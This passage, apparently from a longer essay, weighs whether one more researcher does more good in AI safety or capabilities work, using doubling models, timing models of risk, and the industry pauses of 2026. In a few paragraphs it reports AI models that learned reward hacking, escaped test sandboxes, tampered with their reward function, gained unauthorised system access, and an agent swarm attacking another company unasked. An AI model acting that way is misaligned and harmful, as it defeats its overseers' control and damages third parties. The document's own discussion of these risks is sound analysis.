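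Safety researchers need different amounts of compute. A theorist needs very little, while someone studying the internal workings of large models may need a great deal and have to compete with capabilities teams for it. If a shortage of compute reduces what one more person can contribute equally in safety and capabilities research, it doesn't favor either field. Overall, the shortage probably holds back safety research less, which makes one more person more useful there.

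### When AI does the research

The example assumed that people do all the research, which is no longer true. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with some independence) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. The median researcher's use of these agents came to more than $600 a day at public prices. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on agents was doubling roughly every month.

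An AI agent can run all day and achieve nothing, so running time and spending are poor measures of useful work. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software, using language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributors' days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2 per cent a year earlier. This is some evidence of faster engineering, but it does not measure how much faster research progresses as a result.

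How agents change one person's contribution depends on whether they can work without supervision. Suppose that an agent contributes as much in a day as a person, and that all the agents would carry on working without her. The capabilities workforce is then equivalent to 41,000 people instead of 10,000, and her effect on the date falls from nine hours to about two. If safety researchers use agents to the same extent, her effect there falls by the same proportion, and the break-even horizon remains 28 years. But if agents can work only under supervision, the work of the agents she supervises would be lost without her. She then still accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total, and automation has not reduced her effect.

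OpenAI's figures are closer to the second case for now. OpenAI reports that when its agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. People still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would also work under human supervision, but it might need far fewer supervisors.

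Early capabilities work would lose more of its value than early safety work even if AI eventually sped up both fields equally. Suppose that both fields proceed at today's speed for nine years, and that in the tenth AI makes both ten times as productive. If someone who would have worked on capabilities for the first nine years didn't, the field would have nine person-years of work to make up. At its final speed of 100,000 person-years a year, that would take less than an hour, compared with nearly eight hours at today's speed. In the doubling model, a safety worker's effect depends on her share of all the safety research done before advanced AI arrives. The faster final year raises that total from 10,000 to 19,000 person-years, so her effect falls by only about half. The break-even horizon drops from 28 years to about five.

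But AI may not accelerate both fields equally. One forecaster rated how easily AI could speed up five areas of each field. Capabilities averaged 6.5 out of 10 and safety 5.2, mainly because capabilities research has clearer measures of success and relies more on engineering than on new ideas. Some safety work still scored higher than some capabilities work. Testing models for dangerous abilities, for example, outscored improving the algorithms for pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. Alignment theory scored lowest. The forecaster spent only about a week on the exercise and warned that the results depend on how one weighs the factors.

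A critic of the forecast expected safety research to do better, because many areas of it can progress through tasks that take minutes or hours, while improving very capable systems requires testing them on tasks that take weeks or months. If the forecaster is right, safety research will depend on people for longer, and one more person's work will keep more of its effect there than in capabilities. If AI takes over safety research first, the advantage of the safety job will shrink.

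Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, considers it implausible that doubling the number of virtual researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, as standard models assume. Researchers have to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, which is a reason to expect limits on how much extra researchers can speed up either capabilities or safety work. If he is right, one more person doing the same tasks as a million agents would add even less than the standard models imply, but someone who removed an obstacle to coordinating the agents could add a great deal. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

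In safety research, one such task is making problems suitable for agents to work on. For example, a reliable test of whether a monitoring method catches deceptive models would let many agents try to improve the method without a person judging every attempt. The person who designed the test would then contribute through all the agents' work. Money could also do more than it does now. Forethought points out that once AI can do a particular job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled AI workers as it can pay for, without having to search for them. A donor who cannot find enough good safety researchers to hire today might therefore do more by saving some of the money for AI researchers later, provided that they arrive early enough to be useful and that the donor can buy the compute to run them.

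## Whether faster AI leaves too little time for safety

In the example above, the capabilities worker brought advanced AI forward by nine hours and left the probability of a good outcome unchanged. But safety researchers need to finish their work before advanced AI arrives. If it arrives sooner, they will have done less, which may make a good future slightly less likely even though it would come slightly sooner.

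### The value of an extra year

Let p(t) be the probability of a good outcome if advanced AI arrives at time t, and let p′(t) be the probability gained per extra year before it arrives. If the end date is fixed, an acceleration of δt gains a fraction p·δt/T of the whole good future, as before. It also lowers the probability by p′(t)·δt, which costs that fraction of the good future. Speed therefore pays only if

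p′(t) < p / T

The test doesn't depend on the length of the acceleration, so it is the same for a worker who saves an hour and a company that saves a year. It doesn't depend on replaceability either, because if others would have done the work anyway, both effects shrink in the same proportion. If the end date can move, any positive p′(t) counts against speed.

With a horizon of a million years and p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.00008 percentage points a year. Suppose an extra year before AI arrives raises the probability of a good outcome by one percentage point. A worker who brings AI forward by 0.001 years then lowers that probability by 0.001 points. The time she saves is worth only 0.00000008 points, so the harm is 12,500 times the benefit.

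The doubling model gives a rough value for p′(t). In the earlier example, an eleventh year would add a tenth to the safety field's total effort, or about 0.14 doublings. At two percentage points per doubling, that cuts the risk by about 0.28 points, which is more than 3,000 times the threshold. The capabilities worker shortens the ten years by one ten-thousandth and removes the same fraction of the safety research, while one more safety worker adds a thousandth. It would take ten capabilities workers to undo what one safety worker adds, because the capabilities field is ten times as large.

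Someone unsure how much a year of delay would raise the probability of a good outcome can use the expected value. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it adds one percentage point and a 99 per cent chance that it adds nothing, the expected gain is still 125 times the threshold. But p′(t) could also be negative, for example if delay exposes humanity to other dangers for longer, and a small chance of that could cancel the benefit. On the impersonal view, then, the main effect of capabilities work may also be on the probability of a good outcome, and whether the work does good depends almost entirely on whether delay raises or lowers that probability.

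### Why time might help

The doubling model treats a year as an amount of labour that a larger field could replace. But some research has to happen in sequence, and extra people cannot speed it up much. One alignment researcher illustrated this with a toy model in which aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years are four problems that each take 25 years from start to finish.

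In this model, there is just enough time if AI is 26 years away. If AI arrives two years sooner, the four long problems are left unfinished, even if the people who sped it up also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work. The model's author uses it against a common defence of mixed research, that two units of alignment progress justify one unit of capabilities progress. On this argument, such research uses up years that adding researchers can't replace, mostly for results that a larger field could have produced anyway.

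The author expects studies of how current systems behave to be the easiest work to divide among many researchers, and theories of how minds pursue goals to be the hardest. Einstein spent years rethinking basic concepts to arrive at general relativity, and some fields didn't get past their mistakes until a new generation came along. If alignment needs three such rounds, one after another, five years will probably not be enough, however many people join. AIs that think faster than people might shorten the sequence, but only if they can do this conceptual work.

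Nobody knows how long the sequential research will take, so in the toy model any given nine hours has a very small chance of deciding the outcome. If the research is equally likely to finish at any time in the next 100 years, and a good outcome depends only on whether it finishes before AI arrives, each extra year makes a good outcome one percentage point more likely. For a year to be worth as little as the threshold, the finishing date would have to be spread evenly over 1.25 million years. A year could also be worth almost nothing to someone who is nearly certain that the research will finish well before AI arrives, or that it won't finish in time.

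Institutions also need time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that it could easily take decades of research to reach a mature understanding of AI's risks and how to manage them. He suggested that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them as they find problems, much as they develop products. This would shorten the wait, but each revision takes time, and the faster new models arrive, the fewer revisions companies can make between them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

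Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than it could check them. These environments are the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, and a badly made one can teach the model to cheat by earning the reward without doing the task. In April Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments it was using, for faults that ranged from cheating to broken tasks.

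To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its isolated test system and attack other organisations' computers, and it would tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less. So a month's freeze gave Anthropic time to find and fix faults of a kind that can make a model dangerous. This evidence comes from the company itself and doesn't show how much the overall risk fell, but it is more direct than evidence from a toy model.

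Some problems went undetected despite the freeze. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The company suspects that faulty environments were partly to blame, and admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about them. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

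### Whether safety research has to wait

Extra time is useful only if researchers can use it, and perhaps they can't do much until they have nearly final systems to study. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* describes its author's decision to give up research on AI strategy because the conclusions depended on what kind of AI would eventually arrive. Safety research on language models was also impossible before language models existed. The paper also argues that capabilities research is probably slower now than it would be later, with more computing power and better neuroscience. If the field waited, progress might come in a spurt that left little time to learn from each new system.

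One participant in the discussion asked whether we should prefer ten years to work on the problem, with the right kind of AI available only in the last two, or six years with it available throughout. If a year with that AI is worth w years without it, the ten years are worth 8 + 2w and the six are worth 6w. The shorter period is better if w is greater than two, which is plausible if early research is mostly guesswork.

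But a capabilities worker usually can't offer that trade. If she brings every stage of development forward by the same amount, safety researchers get each system sooner but have no more time to study it before the next one arrives. Another participant compared this to making all the safety researchers hibernate for a few years. They would lose those years of work without gaining any time later. Capabilities work helps safety in this way only if it makes progress more gradual.

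Capabilities work might make later progress less abrupt by using up an overhang, meaning abilities that existing systems could have but nobody has yet brought out. Christiano argued that if researchers avoided training models on human feedback, people would underestimate AI for longer, and change would be more abrupt once they realised their mistake. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that using up an overhang itself advances capabilities. For a few years, only a small circle of people knew that models do better when prompted to reason step by step. Once the technique became public, companies trained their models to use it, and capabilities rose significantly.

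The same post warns that a small push today could compound into a much earlier catastrophe. A critic pointed out that exponential growth does not have this effect. If progress is proportional to the current level of capability, a push brings the final date forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. If that would have taken nine hours, the final date comes nine hours sooner.

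The value of an extra year for safety research may also depend on when it comes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He says that studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, the need for realistic systems to study was a good reason not to slow down in 2023, but extra time is worth more now that such systems exist.

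A writer who favours acceleration argues that planes, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them on a large scale, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. The writer sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines, and finds no evidence that their good behaviour is deceptive. On this view, halting development would mostly interrupt the process that makes AI safe.

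Using AI systems does reveal problems that testing misses, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Engineers can redesign a plane after it crashes, but people can't learn from a failure that no one survives. Amodei points to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. The economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe.

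A commenter pointed out that learning from use is also easier when change is slower. A company can keep selling its current models while it delays the next one, so people gain more experience with each level of ability before facing a higher one. The history of planes and lifts is therefore a good argument against keeping AI in the laboratory, but a weak one for developing it faster.

### Estimates of the risk removed by delay

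Few published estimates exist of how much a year of delay would reduce risk, and they are judgements rather than measurements. Amodei believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gives no figure, but if the extra time halved a 20 per cent risk, each year would reduce it by 5 to 10 percentage points.

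A critic of Anthropic puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 20 per cent if the company leads its rivals by only three months, and expects it to be substantially lower if the company leads by two or three years and spends that time well on safety. If "substantially lower" means 10 per cent, each extra year lowers the risk by about four to six percentage points. Both estimates concern time spent on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, so an ordinary year earlier on could reduce the risk by much less.

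Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of one or two years would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research.

The writer who favours acceleration thinks that the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would not meaningfully reduce it. They would accept a year's delay to remove ten percentage points of risk, but not ten years' delay to remove one point, because people would die in the meantime. The table shows how short the good future would have to be for speed to be worthwhile on the impersonal view, with p = 0.8.

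| Probability gained per extra year | Speed pays only if the horizon is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 8 years |
| 1 point | 80 years |
| 0.28 points (the doubling model) | 290 years |
| 0.1 points (one point for ten years' delay) | 800 years |
| 0.00008 points | 1 million years |

Even the trade that the writer rejects is worth making if the good future would last longer than 800 years. Anyone who defends acceleration on the impersonal view therefore has to argue that delay adds almost no safety, that it does harm, or that we should not count on such a long future.

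### The pauses of 2026

A company can change the date by more than the hours that one worker can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. OpenAI used the pause to attack its research systems to find weaknesses, make them more secure and extend its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so some of the slowdown will outlast the pause.

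After its own incidents, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in higher-risk environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a system for detecting attempts to escape or probe those environments. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

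These pauses were long enough for engineering that can be divided among many people, such as isolating computers and monitoring models, but they added very little time for research that must be done in sequence. If the hardest part of alignment is conceptual, a few weeks spent on containment will help mainly by reducing the chance that a misaligned model does serious damage before anyone has solved the underlying problem.

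In November Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down enough to steer it. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company.

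Lifland estimated that applying the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect.

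If each extra year is worth one percentage point, two months are worth about 0.17 points and three days less than 0.01. Any safety benefit from Anthropic's six-week postponement therefore has to come mainly from the work done during it. Moving 100 people between capabilities and safety work could matter more, because the safety field had only about 1,100 people in 2025.

Häggström called for AI development to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes, optimistically, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

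Outsiders also can't check whether the postponement happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company kept releasing products. But its author believes something was delayed, because the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

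No company could easily take an extra year or two alone. According to Mathur, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei's September plan therefore begins with independent evaluators inside each company, who could verify a slowdown. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

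The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself. Governments were less willing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

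If companies agreed to wait until their safeguards met a fixed standard, one more capabilities worker would do less harm. Models might be ready for the next stage nine hours sooner, but the companies would then wait nine hours longer for the safeguards. For now, each company sets its own standard and decides when its safeguards meet it, so faster capabilities work can still leave less time for safety.

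## Whether faster AI can make a good outcome more likely

People who favour acceleration argue that faster AI also raises p in some ways, and that these gains could outweigh the loss of time for safety research. If they are right, the capabilities worker makes a good future more likely as well as sooner, and her nine hours could matter much more than nine extra hours of that future.

### Dangers that build up during a wait

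State risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep nuclear weapons. Transition risk comes from passing through a change, such as the arrival of advanced AI, and people face it once, however long they wait. Waiting can lower the transition risk of AI by giving people time to prepare. But if a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, every year without it adds state risk.

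A simple model finds the best time to launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits its central condition to Binder (2021) and to later work by Bostrom. Suppose that dangers other than AI have a constant chance h of causing extinction each year. A superintelligence launched at time t is aligned with probability p(t). If it is aligned, all danger ends, and if not, everyone dies. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

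e^(−ht) × p(t)

Waiting increases this product as long as p′(t)/p(t), the yearly proportional growth in p, is greater than h, the yearly background hazard rate.

Now suppose that the launch risk, x = 1 − p, falls at a steady rate s. Then p′ = s·x, and waiting stops being worthwhile when

x = h / (h + s)

If h is 0.1 per cent a year and s is 10 per cent a year, the best launch risk is just under 1 per cent. Reaching that level from 20 per cent takes about 30 years. The table shows how the answer changes with h.

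| Background hazard per year | Best risk at launch | Wait, starting from 20% | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 76 years | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80.0% |

Natural dangers such as asteroids give almost no reason to hurry. Ord infers from the fossil record that their chance of causing extinction in a century is less than one in 1,000, which corresponds to the first row at most. Human-made dangers are greater, but nobody can measure them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate, based on Ord's educated guesses, that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade is 1.85 per cent. That is about 0.19 per cent a year from all causes, including AI, which h should exclude.

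State risk is still a much better reason to hurry than the extra good years. With a background hazard of h a year, the probability that an extra year must add to justify the delay rises from the last section's p/T to p × (h + 1/T). For p = 0.8 and a horizon of a million years, a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year raises the threshold from 0.00008 percentage points to 0.08. But in the doubling model an extra year added 0.28 points, so hurrying would be worthwhile only if the hazard were above 0.35 per cent a year.

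Even if faster AI took no time away from safety research, the capabilities worker would add little to p. Nine fewer hours of exposure to a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would raise p by 0.00008 percentage points, about one thirty-sixth of what the safety worker adds.

People who think AI is fairly safe have more reason to hurry. *A case for capabilities work on AI as net positive* puts the risk from AI at between 0.1 and 10 per cent. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent and safety improving by 10 per cent a year, someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should launch at once, but someone who puts it at 10 per cent should wait 23 years. The paper compares AI to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1,000 units and a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000, which is worth 400 on average. That is a good reason to take the gamble at some point. But if waiting a year raised the chance of winning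 to 71 per cent, the gamble would be worth 420, so it would be better to wait.

The timing model also assumes that a successful launch ends all danger. One forum commenter pointed out that the invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, yet it left a permanent risk that rises and falls with world politics. If advanced AI also leaves a permanent risk, its earlier arrival replaces one ongoing risk with another, and helps only if the new risk is smaller.

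Present AI systems may already add to state risk. In Gan's model of a leading AI company, a slowdown prolongs exposure to the current system, while the risk from each advance in capability stays the same unless safety research reduces it. In the model, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI is 75 per cent at full speed, but it falls to 8 per cent if the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then develops AI up to a year behind schedule. This holds even if safety research is roughly 30 per cent less productive than the scenario assumes. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the result shows only that the state risk added by a delay need not outweigh the benefit of more time for safety research.

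### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, make a case for speeding up technology in general. Suppose that the yearly chance of catastrophe, δ, depends on the level of technology, A. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances when it is at level A, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Going through a dangerous stretch twice as fast halves the risk from that stretch. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen, and a temporary burst of speed cannot make that more certain. If the hazard does fall towards zero, moving faster gets us to safety sooner.

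The hazard might fall because people get richer. Extra consumption then matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they sacrifice more consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the hazard can rise at first and then decline if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. In their example, the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

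These conditions fit AI poorly. The result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can happen when it doesn't. In their example, the hazard is A multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to A. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.9, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If someone speeds A up to (1 + t)^1.1, total risk becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. A capabilities worker is in a similar position if she brings AI forward while alignment research and institutions develop no faster than before.

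Getting rich enough to want more safety may also take too long. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, one participant asked why many of the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years when people worried about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. The simulation in the 2024 version still runs for 400 years. If advanced AI is only a few years away, most of the new wealth will arrive with it or after it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that an AI's values might be locked in before people recognise the danger, and people might then never take the measures that would reduce the risk.

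Rivalry is also an obstacle. Another participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries that fear conquest may spend heavily on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume in their main results that policy strikes the best balance between consumption and safety, but they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

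The main difficulty is that much of the danger from AI may be transition risk. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. They let the hazard vary with the speed of progress as Ȧ^ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people develop it. Faster development makes each step more dangerous if ζ is above 1 and safer if ζ is below 1.

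Good policy can make speed safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases protects against the risks of many biological experiments at once, so it costs less per experiment if they all happen in the same year. Safety equipment that every laboratory must buy doesn't have this advantage. In AI, rushing seems to make each step riskier, as Anthropic's faulty training environments suggest.

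A commenter under *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argued that if risk is low today but very high at its peak, moving towards the peak may be worse than staying where we are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in effect, that staying there for ever makes catastrophe certain as long as there is any risk, though they acknowledge that the catastrophe could take an extremely long time to arrive if the risk is low enough. The commenter also suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth, which is closer to what the safety worker does.

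In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner claim that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. They also write that this rate can be finite if faster experimentation makes each experiment riskier. If the safest rate is positive, stopping forever is not the safest choice, but AI could still be advancing faster than that rate now. Some readers have taken the theory much too far. The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the passage about a finite rate, but concludes that waiting does not eliminate risk and that the only way to escape it is to outrun it.

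### If advanced AI might never come

The argument for safety work assumes that AI will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes another possibility, that the rapid technological growth of recent centuries was an anomaly and will level off as bottlenecks multiply and innovations become rare. A permanent ban could also prevent advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, propose a treaty with no end date, though they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

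On the impersonal view, never developing AI could be nearly as bad as extinction. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, a millionth of a billion-year future. Ord's doubts about advancing progress are not reasons against preventing this. He accepts that progress may be better than stasis, and that we may need to protect progress if it is fragile.

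But one more capabilities worker probably does little to prevent permanent stagnation. Suppose that the doubling model applies here too and that a future without AI is worth nothing, an assumption that favours capabilities work. For one of 10,000 capabilities workers to do as much good as the safety worker, doubling the capabilities field would have to lower the chance that AI never arrives by 25 percentage points. That chance would have to be at least 25 per cent already, which is hard to believe given how much companies are investing. If it were 5 per cent and doubling the field halved it, the capabilities worker would do a tenth as much good as the safety worker.

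A permanent ban depends more on politics than on technical progress, so the capabilities worker could help only by getting advanced AI built before the ban. In the timing model, a yearly chance of a permanent ban adds to h. A temporary ban would do much less harm. A thirty-year ban, with a yearly hazard of 0.1 per cent, would lower the chance of a good outcome by about 3 per cent of its value, and safety research during the ban could easily make up for that. Hurrying to avoid a ban could also cause one if it led to a serious accident.

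### Which design and which developer come first

Capabilities work could raise p without bringing AI forward if it helped a safer kind of system to arrive first. As mentioned earlier, *When capabilities work is the safe bet* makes this case for language models. Let L be the chance that the first superintelligence is a language model, and let d₁ and d₂ be the chances of catastrophe from a language model and from some other design. The total risk is

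L × d₁ + (1 − L) × d₂

Suppose that L is 50 per cent, d₁ is 20 per cent and d₂ is 80 per cent, so that the total risk is 50 per cent. Suppose also that someone could change any one of these numbers by a tenth of its value. If she made language models safer, d₁ would fall to 18 per cent and the total risk would fall by one percentage point. If she worked on their capabilities instead, L would rise to 55 per cent and the total risk would fall by three points. Making the other designs safer would lower d₂ to 72 per cent and reduce the total risk the most, by four points. In the post's own example, capabilities work on language models also does more good than safety work on them.

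The post's author warns that the equal changes of a tenth are arbitrary, and that raising L could be much harder because so many people already work on language models. This is a serious problem for the argument. In a field of 10,000 people, one more person would match the safety worker's 0.003 points only if doubling the field raised L by about 33 percentage points. If language models are already almost certain to come first, L can rise very little.

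The effects of the work may also be hard to confine to one design. Language models now write much of the code in AI research, so better ones could speed up whatever eventually replaces them. It is also not certain that language models are the safer kind, as Anthropic's experiment with faulty environments showed. But an early lead for one design could last. A forum commenter compared this to the Linux kernel, where later programmers have had to build on Linus Torvalds's decision to keep out the programming language C++.

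The same formula applies to developers, where L is the chance that the more careful one finishes first. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could give China a decisive military advantage and lead to lasting authoritarian control. A country with such fears has a stronger reason to hurry than humanity as a whole. If its leaders saw a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything to a rival, the timing model implies that they should launch at a 9 per cent risk of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner also warns that an international race would itself create extreme risks. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the risk depends partly on market structure and institutions, because these affect how developers trade speed against safety.

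A lead can make AI safer if the leader uses the time for safety work. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving its best models. The leader could therefore delay for about a year without falling behind. Work that lengthens the lead allows a longer delay, and if the leader uses all the extra time for safety work, AI as a whole need not arrive any sooner.

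This is the best case for a capabilities job. The estimates from the critic of Anthropic in the last section imply that an extra year of lead, if used well, lowers the risk by roughly four to six percentage points. Nine hours of lead would then lower it by about 0.005 points, compared with 0.003 points for the safety worker. The capabilities worker might gain her company more than nine hours, because she makes up a larger share of its staff than of the field's.

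But this works only if her company is ahead, rivals do not copy or steal her results, and managers later spend the time on safety. If she gains nine hours and the leader spends less than about three fifths of them on safety work, the safety job does more good. Leads gained years in advance are especially unlikely to last when companies are so closely matched.

### Stored-up computing power

If AI research stops while chip factories keep running, companies will have more computing power when it resumes, and progress may then be more abrupt. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Its computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the research speed. If the company stopped for a year and then went back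 to putting half of its computing power into capabilities research, it would start at twice its original speed and reach the same point in about 11 months. The year's pause would delay that point by only about five months, and safety researchers would have less time to study each new system.

After a year's wait, the company could instead follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power rather than half, and put the computing power this frees up into safety research. The extra computing power is therefore dangerous mainly if nobody limits how companies use it. Governments could also limit the number of chips, which are easier to detect and monitor than ideas. A long pause would probably give investors less reason to buy chips, whereas Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate with or without a pause.

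Some people want AI to arrive early because computing power is still scarce. One forum commenter argued that an advanced system has few places to escape to when a single copy needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 suggests that this protection is already weak, at least for today's systems.

One worker barely changes the amount of stored-up computing power. If she turns down the capabilities job and AI arrives nine hours later, companies will have about 0.14 per cent more of it by then. The argument also supports only some kinds of capabilities work. Someone who develops better algorithms may help companies use existing computing power gradually, but a chip designer adds to the stock.

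### Speeding up everyone or only some

Economic growth, the possibility of stagnation and background dangers such as nuclear war are reasons to speed up AI as a whole. Rivalry and differences in design are reasons to help one developer or one kind of system get ahead of the others, and they would be just as strong if advanced AI arrived no sooner. An engineer who cites the risk of nuclear war to justify her job therefore has to show that speeding up AI in general is good. If she says that her company is more careful than its rivals, she has to show that the results of her work will mostly stay within the company.

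Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that several years of it could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Ord accepts that such selective progress may be good, but he points out that if advancing all technologies together is bad and advancing some of them is good, then advancing the rest is probably even worse than advancing them all.

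For the researcher with two job offers, much depends on whether the company publishes her method for training models more efficiently. If it does, every developer can train more capable models on the same budget, and the careful ones gain no lead. If it keeps the method secret, it may gain a lead for a few months, until someone leaves for a rival or another team discovers the same thing. The company could publish a method that works only for an unusually safe design without directly helping other designs, but her method makes AI cheaper to train in general.

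## Whether safety work also speeds up AI

Premise 3 of the argument is that safety work does not much change when advanced AI arrives. The comparison of the two job offers relied on this premise and included only what the safety worker adds to p. But some safety research also makes advanced AI arrive sooner, which leaves less time for other safety research.

Safety work can speed up AI by bringing in money. People pay more for a model that does what they ask, and the revenue attracts investors and pays for more chips and researchers. Safety work can also build trust, so that a developer that has held a model back may release it, or let it act more freely, once it looks safe enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that developers can't make good use of unsafe or uncontrollable systems in automated research, so unsolved alignment problems may hold back capabilities. Even the researcher's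 safety offer, a job finding ways to detect when a model deceives its users, could have this effect, because a company that trusts its deception tests will let its agents do more research unsupervised.

### The dispute over human feedback

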